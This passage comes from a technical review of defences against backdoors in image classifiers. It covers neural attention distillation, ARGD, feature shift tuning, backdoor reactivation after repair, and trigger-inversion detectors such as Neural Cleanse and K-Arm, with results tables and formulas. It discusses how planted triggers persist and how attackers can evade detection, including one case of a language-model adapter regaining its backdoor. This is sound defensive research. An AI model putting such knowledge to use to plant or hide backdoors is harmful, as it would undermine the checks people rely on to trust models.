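| Refool | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 | 82.38 | 80.73 |
| Average | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 | 83.50 | 80.83 |

NAD cut the average attack success rate from 99.04% to 7.22% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.66 points. The other repairs were less effective against the attacks and lowered clean accuracy more, by 2.89 to 3.69 points.

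Trojan was NAD's worst case, and it accounts for nearly half of what remained. Over the other five attacks the average is 4.74%. NAD still beat every rival on Trojan, by 52.13 points over fine-tuning, 21.37 over fine-pruning and 21.62 over MCR. (The paper's text gives the last margin as 18.77 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

Fine-tuning did worst against the clean-label and Trojan attacks, and so did NAD, as one would expect if its fine-tuned teacher holds it back.

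Some of the results for competing defences look too weak. Fine-pruning includes a round of fine-tuning, yet BadNets still had a 99.73% attack success rate after it, compared with 17.18% after fine-tuning alone. Li and colleagues suspect that the last layer of such a small network has too few neurons to separate the backdoor from normal behaviour. That would explain why pruning doesn't help, but not why it cancels the benefit of fine-tuning.

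The fine-tuning results also depend heavily on how the defender alters the clean images. In the main comparison, which combined several alterations, fine-tuning cut SIG's success rate to 9.18%. In a separate test that used only 3-by-3 blank squares, the rate stayed at 99.95%. That gap is about three times NAD's average lead over fine-tuning. Trojan's rate was lower with the squares alone, at 50.22% compared with 71.76% in the main comparison. NAD's own results also vary slightly. Another table in the same paper lists BadNets at 3.81% and Blend at 3.04% after NAD, so differences of about a point between methods mean little.

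### Setting β without knowing the attack

Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, so their average attack success rate of 7.22% may be optimistic. If they chose each value using the attack success rate, which can only be measured with the trigger, a real defender should expect a higher rate.

Their rule of raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy drops too far would set a value for each suspect network without any knowledge of the attack. The rule is sound if a larger $\beta$ always weakens the backdoor, as it did in their tests. But when Xia and colleagues repeated the experiment, SIG succeeded on 11.78% of triggered images after NAD and 9.12% after plain fine-tuning. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, BadNets also survived NAD better than fine-tuning. Both gaps could be chance, but they give a defender little reason to assume that a larger $\beta$ is always safer.

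*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* objects more generally to tuning any repair, because tuning can only protect clean accuracy and the images used to measure that accuracy come out of an already small clean set. A defender who picks the most accurate result will tend to pick a small $\beta$ and a weak repair. Li and colleagues' rule avoids this by deliberately giving up some accuracy, but the defender has to guess how much.

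Researchers who use NAD in new settings still search for $\beta$. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on backdoors in time-series forecasting models, describes multiplying each default value in the released code by 0.1, 1, 100 and 1,000. Such a wide range suggests that the researchers didn't trust the defaults to carry over.

### Attention relation graph distillation

The method that Xia and colleagues tested alongside NAD, attention relation graph distillation (ARGD), treats a network's response to an image as a graph in which every attention map is a node and every pair of maps has an edge. The weight of an edge is the distance between the two maps:

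$$E^{ij} = \left\| \Gamma(T^i) - \Gamma(T^j) \right\|_2$$

Here $T^i$ is the map at depth $i$, and $\Gamma$ resizes the two maps to the same height and width. The student pays a penalty when its edges differ from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}} = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left( E_T^{ij} - E_S^{ij} \right)^2$$

Maps at $k = 3$ depths give three edges. The term that compares each student map with every teacher map gives more weight to the pairs that a small trained component scores as most closely related. Without this term and the edge term, ARGD reduces to NAD.

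Xia and colleagues compared the relations between attention maps for one BadNets image. In the teacher, the edge between the first and second maps had weight 0.890 and the edge between the second and third had 0.873. The corresponding weights were 0.984 and 0.734 in the NAD student, and 0.913 and 0.794 in the ARGD student. The ARGD student's weights were closer to the teacher's on both edges.

| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning | NAD | ARGD |
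|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 4.56% | 3.29% | 2.10% |
| Trojan | 99.81% | 3.57% | 2.91% | 1.97% |
| Blend | 79.42% | 3.08% | 2.33% | 0.12% |
| SIG | 99.98% | 9.12% | 11.78% | 1.83% |
| Clean-label | 45.94% | 11.42% | 9.56% | 5.32% |
| Refool | 100% | 5.96% | 4.02% | 3.12% |

ARGD had the lowest attack success rate in every row. It also kept more clean accuracy, averaging 80.38% against 79.04% for NAD. The paper's headline claim, a reduction of up to 94.85% relative to NAD, refers to Blend, where the attack success rate was 2.33% with NAD and 0.12% with ARGD, a difference of about two points. The reduction of nearly ten points on SIG matters more.

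Xia and colleagues describe their Trojan trigger in the same terms as Li and colleagues, as a 3-by-3 square optimised from the last fully connected layer, but in their experiment it was one of the easiest backdoors to remove. NAD reduced its attack success rate to 2.91%, compared with 19.63% in Li and colleagues' 2021 experiment, and fine-tuning reduced it to 3.57%, compared with 71.76%. The ARGD results are therefore good evidence that using the relations between attention maps helps a little with backdoors that fine-tuning already mostly removes. They don't show whether ARGD would help against the harder-to-remove Trojan backdoor in Li and colleagues' experiment.

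### The poisoning rate

The trigger was in 5% of the training data in the 2021 Trojan experiment and 20% in the 2022 one. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, showed how much this share can matter. They planted four kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks, poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, and tried to remove each by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked when at least 10% of the data was poisoned, but at 5% or less it failed for BadNets, Blended and an attack whose faint trigger changes from image to image. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, it lowered the average attack success rate across all four attacks only from 89.94% to 74.36%. For BadNets at 1%, the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 99.83%.

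Min and colleagues explain this by looking at the features that the network passes to its last layer. With 10% of the data poisoned, triggered images form a cluster separate from ordinary images of the target class, and retraining the last layer alone is enough to break the link between the trigger and that class. With 1% poisoned, the two groups overlap, and fine-tuning doesn't move the features far enough to separate them.

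They tested this explanation by forcing the features to move. When they replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and retrained the rest of the network, the average success rate fell to 15.11%, at a cost of about three points of clean accuracy. Their full method, feature shift tuning, also starts from a random last layer but trains the whole network, with this objective:

$$\min_{\theta, w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\right] + \alpha \langle w, w^{\text{ori}} \rangle \quad \text{with } \|w\|_2 \text{ fixed}$$

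Here $w$ is the weights of the new last layer, and $w^{\text{ori}}$ is the backdoored weights they replace. The second term is large when $w$ and $w^{\text{ori}}$ point the same way, so training pushes the new layer away from the old one. Over 19 CIFAR-10 settings, the method reduced the average attack success rate to 0.52% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.06% to 93.07%.

Min and colleagues did not test NAD, but its fine-tuned teacher would presumably keep the backdoor at low poisoning rates too. This is uncertain because the effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate. NAD starts at 0.1, while Min and colleagues used 0.01 to 0.03 because larger rates reduced accuracy too much.

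NAD may have done poorly on Trojan partly because Trojan had the lowest poisoning rate of the six attacks in the 2021 experiment, which may have protected the backdoor as much as the trigger did. The trigger probably matters too, because Zhu and colleagues found that Trojan survived fine-tuning far better than BadNets. In the original 2018 attack, half of the retraining images carry the trigger, so a benchmark version with 5% could be harder to remove than the attack it imitates.

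Studies disagree about whether the poisoning rate matters. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* compared rates of 1%, 5% and 10% and found little difference for most repairs. It pooled results across several datasets, architectures and amounts of clean data, all of which changed the outcome more than the poisoning rate did, so the pooling could hide an effect on particular attacks.

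### How much clean data the repair needs

Li and colleagues varied the share of clean training data from 1% to 20%. With 1%, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10, NAD left an average attack success rate of 35.93% and lowered accuracy by 4.69 points. With 20%, or 10,000 images, both NAD and MCR brought the attack success rate almost to zero, while fine-tuning improved a great deal but stayed about ten points behind. Fine-pruning hardly improved with more than 5%.

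Xia and colleagues ran the same comparison on their own backdoored networks, which averaged 81.66% clean accuracy before repair. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy.

| Clean data | Fine-tuning | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.78% / 76.04% | 6.38% / 64.06% | 3.58% / 76.57% |
| 5% | 6.29% / 79.31% | 5.70% / 79.04% | 2.41% / 80.38% |
| 10% | 6.66% / 80.75% | 5.18% / 80.69% | 3.01% / 81.21% |
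| 20% | 4.38% / 82.17% | 3.91% / 82.31% | 2.64% / 82.52% |

In the 2021 experiment, a shortage of clean data left the backdoor partly working. Here, NAD with 500 images left the backdoor weak but lowered accuracy by more than 17 points. Fine-tuning on the same images kept 12 points more accuracy, and its attack success rate was only 1.4 points higher. A defender with that little data would do better to skip the attention term or use ARGD.

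*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* tested defences with even fewer clean images, at 100, 10 and 2 per class. On CIFAR-10, 100 per class is 1,000 images, compared with 2,500 in the standard NAD recipe. With fewer images, NAD lost significantly more clean accuracy and restored the correct labels of fewer triggered images. Most defences that prune neurons degraded less, probably because pruning a neuron requires less learning from the clean images than retraining every weight.

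NAD works best for a defender with 10,000 trustworthy labelled images, but such a defender has less need to use someone else's network.

### Larger comparisons

The same survey is the broadest test of NAD so far, testing 16 repairs against eight attacks on three datasets and four architectures. Overall, NAD performed about as well as plain fine-tuning, but the accuracy it lost varied more from case to case. Only two of the fine-tuning methods clearly beat the plain version. They were the sharpness-aware method of Zhu and colleagues and SAU, which trains the network against perturbations that imitate a trigger.

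The survey used BackdoorBench's default settings for NAD and did not adjust $\beta$ for each attack. Its results are therefore a better guide than the 2021 table to what a defender with no knowledge of the attack can expect. They provide no direct evidence about Trojan, which was not among the eight attacks tested.

NAD's original evaluation was typical of its field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs. Most tested visible patches, and very few tested an attacker who knows the defence. Li and colleagues did test one such attacker, who moved the trigger to the centre of the image. Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that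 success on small datasets did not carry over to harder ones. They also criticise how researchers choose hyperparameters, which are hand-set values such as $\beta$.

NAD worked very well in at least one case, against deliberately weak triggers. *BackWeak* (2025) describes backdoors that an attacker implants by fine-tuning a clean network at a low learning rate, with a trigger that barely affects the network beforehand. NAD erased these backdoors, and the paper's explanation is that such small shifts in a network's features are too fragile to survive more fine-tuning and a penalty on its attention maps. A Trojan attacker, by contrast, optimises the trigger to excite the network strongly. Together with the 2021 results, this suggests that a strong trigger doesn't in itself make a backdoor easier for NAD to remove.

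### Whether a repaired network still holds the backdoor

A network that no longer responds to the original trigger may still contain the backdoor. One way to check is to measure how quickly the network relearns it.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained networks repaired by several methods for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The repaired networks quickly regained the backdoor, while clean networks given the same training didn't learn it. Attack success returned to about 85% on average in networks repaired by feature shift tuning, a method many of the same researchers had introduced a year earlier.

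An attacker usually can't retrain a network that the defender has already repaired, so another attack changes only the input. It adds a faint perturbation to images that already carry the trigger, which raised the success rate by 66.13 percentage points on average. The perturbation rarely worked on images without the trigger, which suggests that it revives the old backdoor rather than fooling the network some other way. Perturbations made for one repair method worked less well on networks repaired with other methods, with an average success rate of 32.1%.

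Min and colleagues trace the problem to where the repaired weights end up. They mixed the backdoored weights $W_0$ and the repaired weights $W_1$ in varying proportions:

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

For most repairs, the backdoor worked on more than 20% of triggered images once the mixture was over half backdoored. When the defender instead fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and correct labels, the backdoor stayed inactive until the mixture was over 80% backdoored. That repair also withstood retraining, after which the backdoor's average success rate was 2.22%, but it requires the real trigger, which a defender doesn't have.

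They did not include NAD. Its high starting learning rate might move the weights further from $W_0$ than a gentler repair does, but no result here shows that it moves them far enough.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different measurements. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) proposes a score for how much of a backdoor remains after repair. The score is the similarity between the behaviour of the neurons involved in the backdoor before and after repair, averaged over all layers. It stayed high across various defences even when the attack success rate was low. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that a repaired add-on for a language model regained its backdoor within one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, while a model that had never had the backdoor did not acquire it.

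Defences designed for this weakness do at least somewhat better. Path-aware minimization, which Min and colleagues proposed in the 2024 paper, pushes the weights away from the backdoored ones. It kept the attack success rate after retraining below 5% in most of their settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) confirms that it holds up against BadNets but finds it unreliable against SIG and Refool. Of the other repairs tested there, only the paper's own method withstood reactivation.

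The most direct evidence on NAD itself comes from *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, where alternative triggers still fooled a repaired network. To distinguish the old backdoor from ordinary weaknesses, the researchers estimated a "backdoor direction", the average difference between the network's internal features on triggered and clean images. They then searched for inputs that produce the target label and move the features in that direction.

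This narrows the search, but it probably doesn't settle whether the attack relies on the old backdoor. The paper defines the backdoor region as every set of features that the last layer assigns to the target label, so an ordinary photograph of the target class also falls inside it. Any pattern that makes the network choose that label is likely to move the features the same way, whether or not it uses the old backdoor. The high success rates show that a network repaired by NAD is still easy to push towards the attacker's label. We can't attribute all of that success to the backdoor without knowing how often the same search succeeds on a network that never had one.

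## How trigger inversion finds a backdoor

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger. The defender keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to build a pattern that makes the network give the same label to every image carrying it. Neural attention distillation may produce a clean network, but it doesn't look for the trigger, so the defender learns nothing about what the attacker planted.

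Finding such a pattern doesn't prove that the network has a backdoor, because a large enough pattern can push a clean network towards any label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) therefore looks for the smallest working pattern for each label, and treats the network as backdoored if one label's pattern is far smaller than the others'. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) note in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* that most later methods build on this one. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which checks models that match images with text, still runs one search per label and looks for an outlier.

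Wang and colleagues also tried a check that Liu, Ma and colleagues had suggested in 2018, which takes less computation than trigger inversion. It checks whether a network's ordinary mistakes concentrate on one label. It consistently failed on one of the Wang group's backdoored networks, a traffic-sign classifier.

### Why the target label is easier to reach

In a clean network that recognises the faces of 1,000 people, a single pattern that makes the network identify everyone as person A has to outweigh whatever distinguishes the other 999, so it will probably have to change much of the picture. If an attacker has planted a backdoor to person A, a small square in the corner is enough for any face. Wang and colleagues call this short path from any input to the target label a shortcut.

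Let $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ be the size of the smallest pattern that sends all images to label $i$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger for the target label $t$. Wang and colleagues expect that

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

The left-hand inequality is true almost by definition, because the attacker's trigger already sends nearly every image to the target label, so the smallest pattern that does so can't be larger than the trigger. The right-hand inequality is an assumption. It holds if the attacker chose a small trigger and the other labels are hard to reach, and both conditions vary from case to case.

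### The search for one label

The defender has to find out where the trigger goes and what it looks like. The search therefore has two unknowns, a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The pattern is an image of the same size as the input. The mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and this number sets how strongly the pattern overwrites the image there. For the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$, in colour channel $c$, the altered image is

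$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j}) \cdot x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j} \cdot \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and a value in between mixes the two. With an original value of 100, a pattern value of 255 and a mask of 0.2, the new value is $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 255 = 131$. Real attackers mostly use masks of only zeros and ones, but the search allows values in between because gradient descent adjusts values in small steps.

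For a label $y_t$ under test, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \cdot |m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $f$ is the network's prediction and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the tested label. The size of the mask, $|m|$, is the sum of its values, so a hundred pixels with a mask value of 0.1 count the same as ten pixels with a mask value of 1.

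The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the optimisation penalises mask size. Making one fully overwritten pixel transparent again reduces the penalty by $\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss whenever the classification loss rises by less than $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too low, the search returns a larger pattern than necessary, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until the pattern stops working.

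No single value suits every label, so Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search to keep more than 99% of the clean images misclassified as the tested label. *BEAGLE* (2023), a paper on reconstructing backdoor attacks from examples, explains that the weight starts small so that the search first finds a pattern that works. The weight then rises gradually to shrink the pattern. Using the same 99% threshold for every label also makes the pattern sizes comparable, since a pattern that needs to fool the model on only half of the images could be much smaller. Wang and colleagues found that detection doesn't depend much on the exact percentage.

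The defender's search resembles the way an attacker tunes a Trojan trigger, but the defender doesn't know which shape or inner neuron the attacker chose. The search therefore has to find the shape as well, and it targets an output label instead of an inner neuron.

### Comparing the labels

The defender doesn't know the target label either, so they repeat the search for every label. A network with ten labels gives ten masks, and the defender checks whether the smallest is suspiciously small compared with the others.

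Suppose the sizes are 12, 62, 70, 75, 80, 84, 90, 95, 100 and 110. Wang and colleagues measure how unusual each one is with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The median of the ten sizes is 82, halfway between 80 and 84. The distances from 82 are 70, 20, 12, 7, 2, 2, 8, 13, 18 and 28, and the median of these distances is 12.5, which is the MAD. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, half of them would lie within about 0.67 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation, about 18.5. The anomaly index of a label with size $s_i$ is its distance from the median in these units:

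$$\text{anomaly index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The smallest mask scores $70 / 18.5 \approx 3.8$. Wang and colleagues mark a label as backdoored if its mask scores above 2 and is smaller than the median, so they would flag this label. The next smallest mask, with size 62, scores 1.1. The largest scores 1.5, and they would not flag its label even if it scored above 2, because a large mask only means that the label is hard to reach.

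The mean and standard deviation would be less reliable than the median and MAD, because the outlier itself distorts them. If the attacker had planted a second backdoor and the mask of size 62 were 15 instead, the standard deviation of the ten sizes would rise to about 32, and the two small masks would lie only 1.9 and 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, short of the threshold of 2. The median and MAD would not change, and the two labels would score 3.8 and 3.6.

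The threshold is rather loose. Wang and colleagues say that a label scoring above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but that figure applies to one label chosen in advance, while the method checks every label and picks the one with the smallest mask. If a clean network's mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of labels would fall more than two units below the median, and a clean network with ten labels would raise a false alarm about a fifth of the time. Real mask sizes may not follow that distribution, so the false alarm rate has to be measured by experiment.

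### What Neural Cleanse detected

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks. They planted four of the backdoors themselves using the BadNets method, poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data. The trigger was a white square in the bottom-right corner, covering about 1% of the image. These four networks recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces from two collections, YouTube Face and PubFig. The other two were face-recognition networks that Liu, Ma and colleagues had attacked and published, each with 2,622 labels. One had a square trigger and the other a watermark, each covering 7% of the image. The attacks worked on at least 97% of triggered images in all six networks.

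All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean versions all scored below 2. In every backdoored network, the target label had the smallest mask. Wang and colleagues first ran the search on the training images, which a defender who downloaded the network wouldn't have. They got the same separation when they repeated it with half of the test images.

On four of the networks the method flagged only the true target label, but it also flagged one uninfected label on the network with the Trojan square and 23 on YouTube Face, which has 1,283 labels. About 29 false alarms would be expected for that many labels if trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, so chance seems a likely explanation. But no label of the clean YouTube Face network scored above 2, so planting the backdoor may also have made it easier to push inputs into some other labels. Wang and colleagues consider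 the false alarms harmless because the flagged labels are more vulnerable than the rest, and because repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable for a defender who intends to repair the network anyway, but false alarms matter more to someone deciding whether to trust a supplier.

The method still detected the backdoor in all four BadNets networks when each pixel of the trigger square had a random colour. Larger triggers eventually escaped detection. On traffic signs, the recovered mask grew with the attacker's square, and once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the target label's mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels, because a network with more labels usually needs larger patterns to push inputs to a clean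 label, so the target label's mask can be larger and still stand out. A Trojan patch covering 7% of the image, on a network with 2,622 labels, is well inside these limits.

Searching all 1,283 labels in YouTube Face took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, an average of 14.6 seconds per label. A full search of the Trojan networks could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues shortened this by stopping early, since most of the search goes into refining a pattern that is roughly right after a few steps. They ran the search briefly for every label, ranking the labels by mask size, and stopped once the 100 labels with the smallest masks had stayed mostly the same for ten steps in a row. This took 35 minutes. They then ran the full search on those 100 labels and on another 100 chosen at random, which they needed to estimate the normal spread of sizes. The whole process took 1.3 hours. It gave an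 anomaly index of 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full search, and nine false alarms instead of 23. They used the same shortcut on the two Trojan networks.

### What the search recovered

The search is meant to reveal the trigger as well as the target label. The table compares the size of the attacker's mask with that of the recovered mask. The last column shows how much the two triggers affect the same neurons. To calculate this, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that each trigger affects most, then divided the number of neurons in both groups by the number in at least one.

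| Network | Attacker's mask | Recovered mask | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BadNets | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face, BadNets | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig, BadNets | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

Trigger inversion recovered the BadNets triggers in the right corner, and they looked roughly like the originals. On three of the four networks they were 8% to 25% smaller. On PubFig, the recovered trigger was less than a third of the original's size. In the colour images, many of the recovered pixels weren't white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. The network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the penalty on mask size removes any pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

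The recovered Trojan triggers appeared in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the originals. The recovered square was about eleven times smaller than the attacker's, and the recovered watermark about six times smaller. Wang and colleagues attribute this to side effects of an attack aimed at particular neurons, which make the backdoor respond to a wider range of triggers. A defender could learn the target label from the recovered pattern, but not what sticker or logo to watch for.

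Even so, the recovered triggers sent more than 97.5% of images to the target label in all six networks, slightly more than the attackers' own triggers did. This is expected, since the search optimises for it. The triggers' small size is better evidence that the search had found the backdoor, because the patterns for clean labels were much larger.

It is less clear for Trojan whether the recovered and original triggers work through the same neurons. Wang and colleagues measured the average activation of the neurons most important to the backdoor. For the Trojan square, it was 2.14 on clean images, 8.10 with the recovered trigger and 17.11 with the original. For the Trojan watermark, it was 1.20, 6.93 and 13.97. Wang and colleagues conclude from results like these that both triggers activate the same backdoor neurons. But the recovered Trojan triggers excited those neurons only about half as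 strongly as the originals, compared with 74% to 89% for BadNets.

The overlap scores in the paper's appendix show a larger gap. An overlap of 0.104 means that only about a fifth of the neurons most affected by the original Trojan trigger are also among those most affected by the recovered one. That is more than the 1% or so that two random groups would share, but for BadNets the share is between 74% and 94%. The recovered Trojan trigger evidently reaches the target label partly through different neurons, so deleting the neurons it excites may not fully repair the network.

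### Spending the search time where it counts

In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested *Neural Cleanse* on 14 ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 labels each, seven with Trojan backdoors and seven clean. The method classified 71% of the networks correctly and took about 61 hours for each. The test was small, but the result is much worse than the perfect separation in the original *Neural Cleanse* paper on the same kind of attack.

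Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to natural features. A dog's nose pasted onto pictures of cats may be enough to make a clean network answer "dog", and an exhaustive search runs long enough that it can find a small pattern of this kind for every clean label. Stopping the search early doesn't fix the problem, and it can rule out the backdoor's target label. In one backdoored 14-label network from the TrojAI contest, the target label's pattern was still larger than most others after ten steps, so a shortlist of five left it out. With early shortlisting, *Neural Cleanse* was 64% accurate on the ImageNet networks.

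Their alternative, K-Arm, borrows from the problem of a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each label is a machine, and playing it means searing away a little more of its pattern. After two rounds on every label, the search usually continues with the label that has the highest score, but 30% of the time it picks one at random, so a label that started badly can recover. The score for label $l$ is

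$$A(l) = \frac{|M_1(l)| - |M(l)|}{t(l)} + \frac{10^5}{|M(l)|}$$

where $M_1(l)$ is the first mask that worked, $M(l)$ is the current one and $t(l)$ is the time spent on the label so far. The first term rewards labels whose masks are shrinking fast and the second rewards labels whose masks are already small. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise fast progress, so this is presumably a slip.) The speed of shrinking is useful because a clean label's mask may start small but then gets stuck, while the target label's keeps shrinking.

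Shen and colleagues also screen labels before the search begins. The poisoned training images come from many classes but all carry the target label, so the network learns to associate their ordinary content with that label too. It therefore scores the target label slightly too high even on clean images. The screening keeps only labels that rank in the top quarter of scores on at least 65% of clean images, which cut the 1,000 ImageNet labels to 20. With screening, K-Arm classified all 14 networks correctly in 224 seconds each, compared with 88% accuracy and about 19,000 seconds without it.

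An attacker who knows about the screening can train the network to keep its score for the target label low on clean images. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 networks, this reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 71.4%. A stronger version reduced detection to 40% and accuracy to 65.5%, a loss of accuracy that users would probably notice.

K-Arm compares the smallest mask with a fixed size instead of using the anomaly index. The cutoff is 300 for the contest's networks and 350 for ImageNet, and Shen and colleagues studied its effect on 40 networks they knew to be clean or backdoored. A defender who has only the suspect network can't test a cutoff this way, so the anomaly index is still useful, though cruder.

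The target label doesn't always end up with the smallest mask. Shen and colleagues followed 100 backdoored networks from each of the first four rounds of the contest. After the first iterations of the search, the target label had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of the networks. This share later rose to about 90% and levelled off. In the other 10%, a clean label was easier to reach than the attacker's target.

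In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the TrojAI contest. The contest scored entries by how likely they were to rate a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team that built K-Arm scored between 0.90 and 0.92 over the first four rounds, which all used image classifiers. Reese and colleagues warn that trigger inversion assumes a small and consistent trigger. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that *Neural Cleanse* and its extensions first proved effective for single triggers in image classifiers.

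### Searching without a mask

Tao and colleagues traced some of the weaknesses of *Neural Cleanse* to the formula that blends the pattern into the image, which multiplies the two unknowns together. The gradients of the classification loss with respect to each are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Delta_{i,j,c}} = m_{i,j} \, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_{i,j,c}} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m_{i,j}} = \sum_c \left(\Delta_{i,j,c} - x_{i,j,c}\right) \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_{i,j,c}}$$

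The search can settle on a mediocre trigger because it hardly changes the pattern where the mask is close to 0, even if a different colour would work better. It also doesn't increase the mask where the pattern has the wrong colour.

The search also tends to leave many faint changes in the image. Tao and colleagues ran it ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 network to find triggers that made it classify aeroplanes as dogs, and many of the mask values lay between 0 and 0.1. One trigger changed 725 pixels and worked on 66% of test images. When they removed its faintest changes, the success rate started to fall quickly at about 150 remaining pixels. Their own method found a trigger that changed 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

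They drop the mask and give each colour value two unknowns, $b_p$ for brightening and $b_n$ for darkening:

$$x' = \text{clip}\left(x + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(b_p) + 1) \cdot 255 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(b_n) + 1) \cdot 255\right)$$

The function $\tanh$ is a smooth step that is flat at both ends, so the brightening is almost zero when $b_p$ is very negative and close to the maximum of 255 when $b_p$ is large. The flat ends make it easy for each pixel to settle at no change or a full change. A single $\tanh$ running from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest where the change is zero, so the search would rarely leave a pixel unchanged. A second term in the loss adds up the changes, much as the mask penalty does.

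Tao and colleagues searched for patterns that make a clean ImageNet classifier mistake one animal for another, using eight pairs of classes. The patterns from *Neural Cleanse* changed about 26,000 pixels, roughly half of the image, and worked on 42% of new images on average. Their own method changed between 432 and 822 pixels, worked on 62% and took about half the time. Since the classifier had no backdoor, these results show that the method is better at finding small patterns, but not that it is better at telling backdoored networks from clean ones.

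Tao and colleagues' search improved the detection of fixed patches only modestly. When they put it into K-Arm and ran it on 300 networks from the contest, accuracy rose by 2 points from just under 90%. It recovered smaller triggers from backdoored networks, with 86 pixels instead of 381 in one case and 351 instead of 616 in another. But a better search also finds smaller patterns for clean labels, and detection depends on the difference in size between those patterns and the ones for backdoored labels.

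TopoTrigger, another method that Reese and colleagues describe, deals with the scattered pixels by penalising patterns made of many separate pieces, since real patches are usually compact. It also runs the search several times, favouring patterns that differ from those already found. A small classifier then uses the candidates' shape, colour and success rate to predict whether the network has a backdoor. This works well when the defender has plenty of known clean and backdoored networks to train the classifier on, and accuracy rose by about ten points for every tenfold increase in their number.

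All of these methods need clean images, though sometimes only a few. Tao and colleagues used 50 to 100, and *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) starts from a single image. The idea is that a backdoored network has learned the trigger as another feature of the target class, so a search that adds features of that class to a clean image should reveal the trigger.

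### Many triggers instead of one

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a single 3-by-3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and ran the inversion repeatedly from different random starting points. The recovered triggers differed from run to run and together formed a continuous range of patterns, many of which worked better than the attacker's own. The network had evidently learned to respond to this whole range, which included the attacker's trigger.

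Qiao and colleagues show several triggers for which the single recovered pattern looked little like the original, even though these were BadNets attacks with triggers of only nine pixels. With a checkerboard trigger, the network also responded to the same checkerboard with black and white swapped, and to some patterns in between. The plain white square in Wang and colleagues' BadNets tests may be easier to recover than most triggers.

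Instead of one trigger, Qiao and colleagues train a small network, the generator, to turn random noise into triggers. They want it to produce all the patterns that work, so its loss has two parts:

$$L = \max\big(0, \; \tau - F(G(z))\big) - \alpha \, \hat{I}\big(G(z); z'\big)$$

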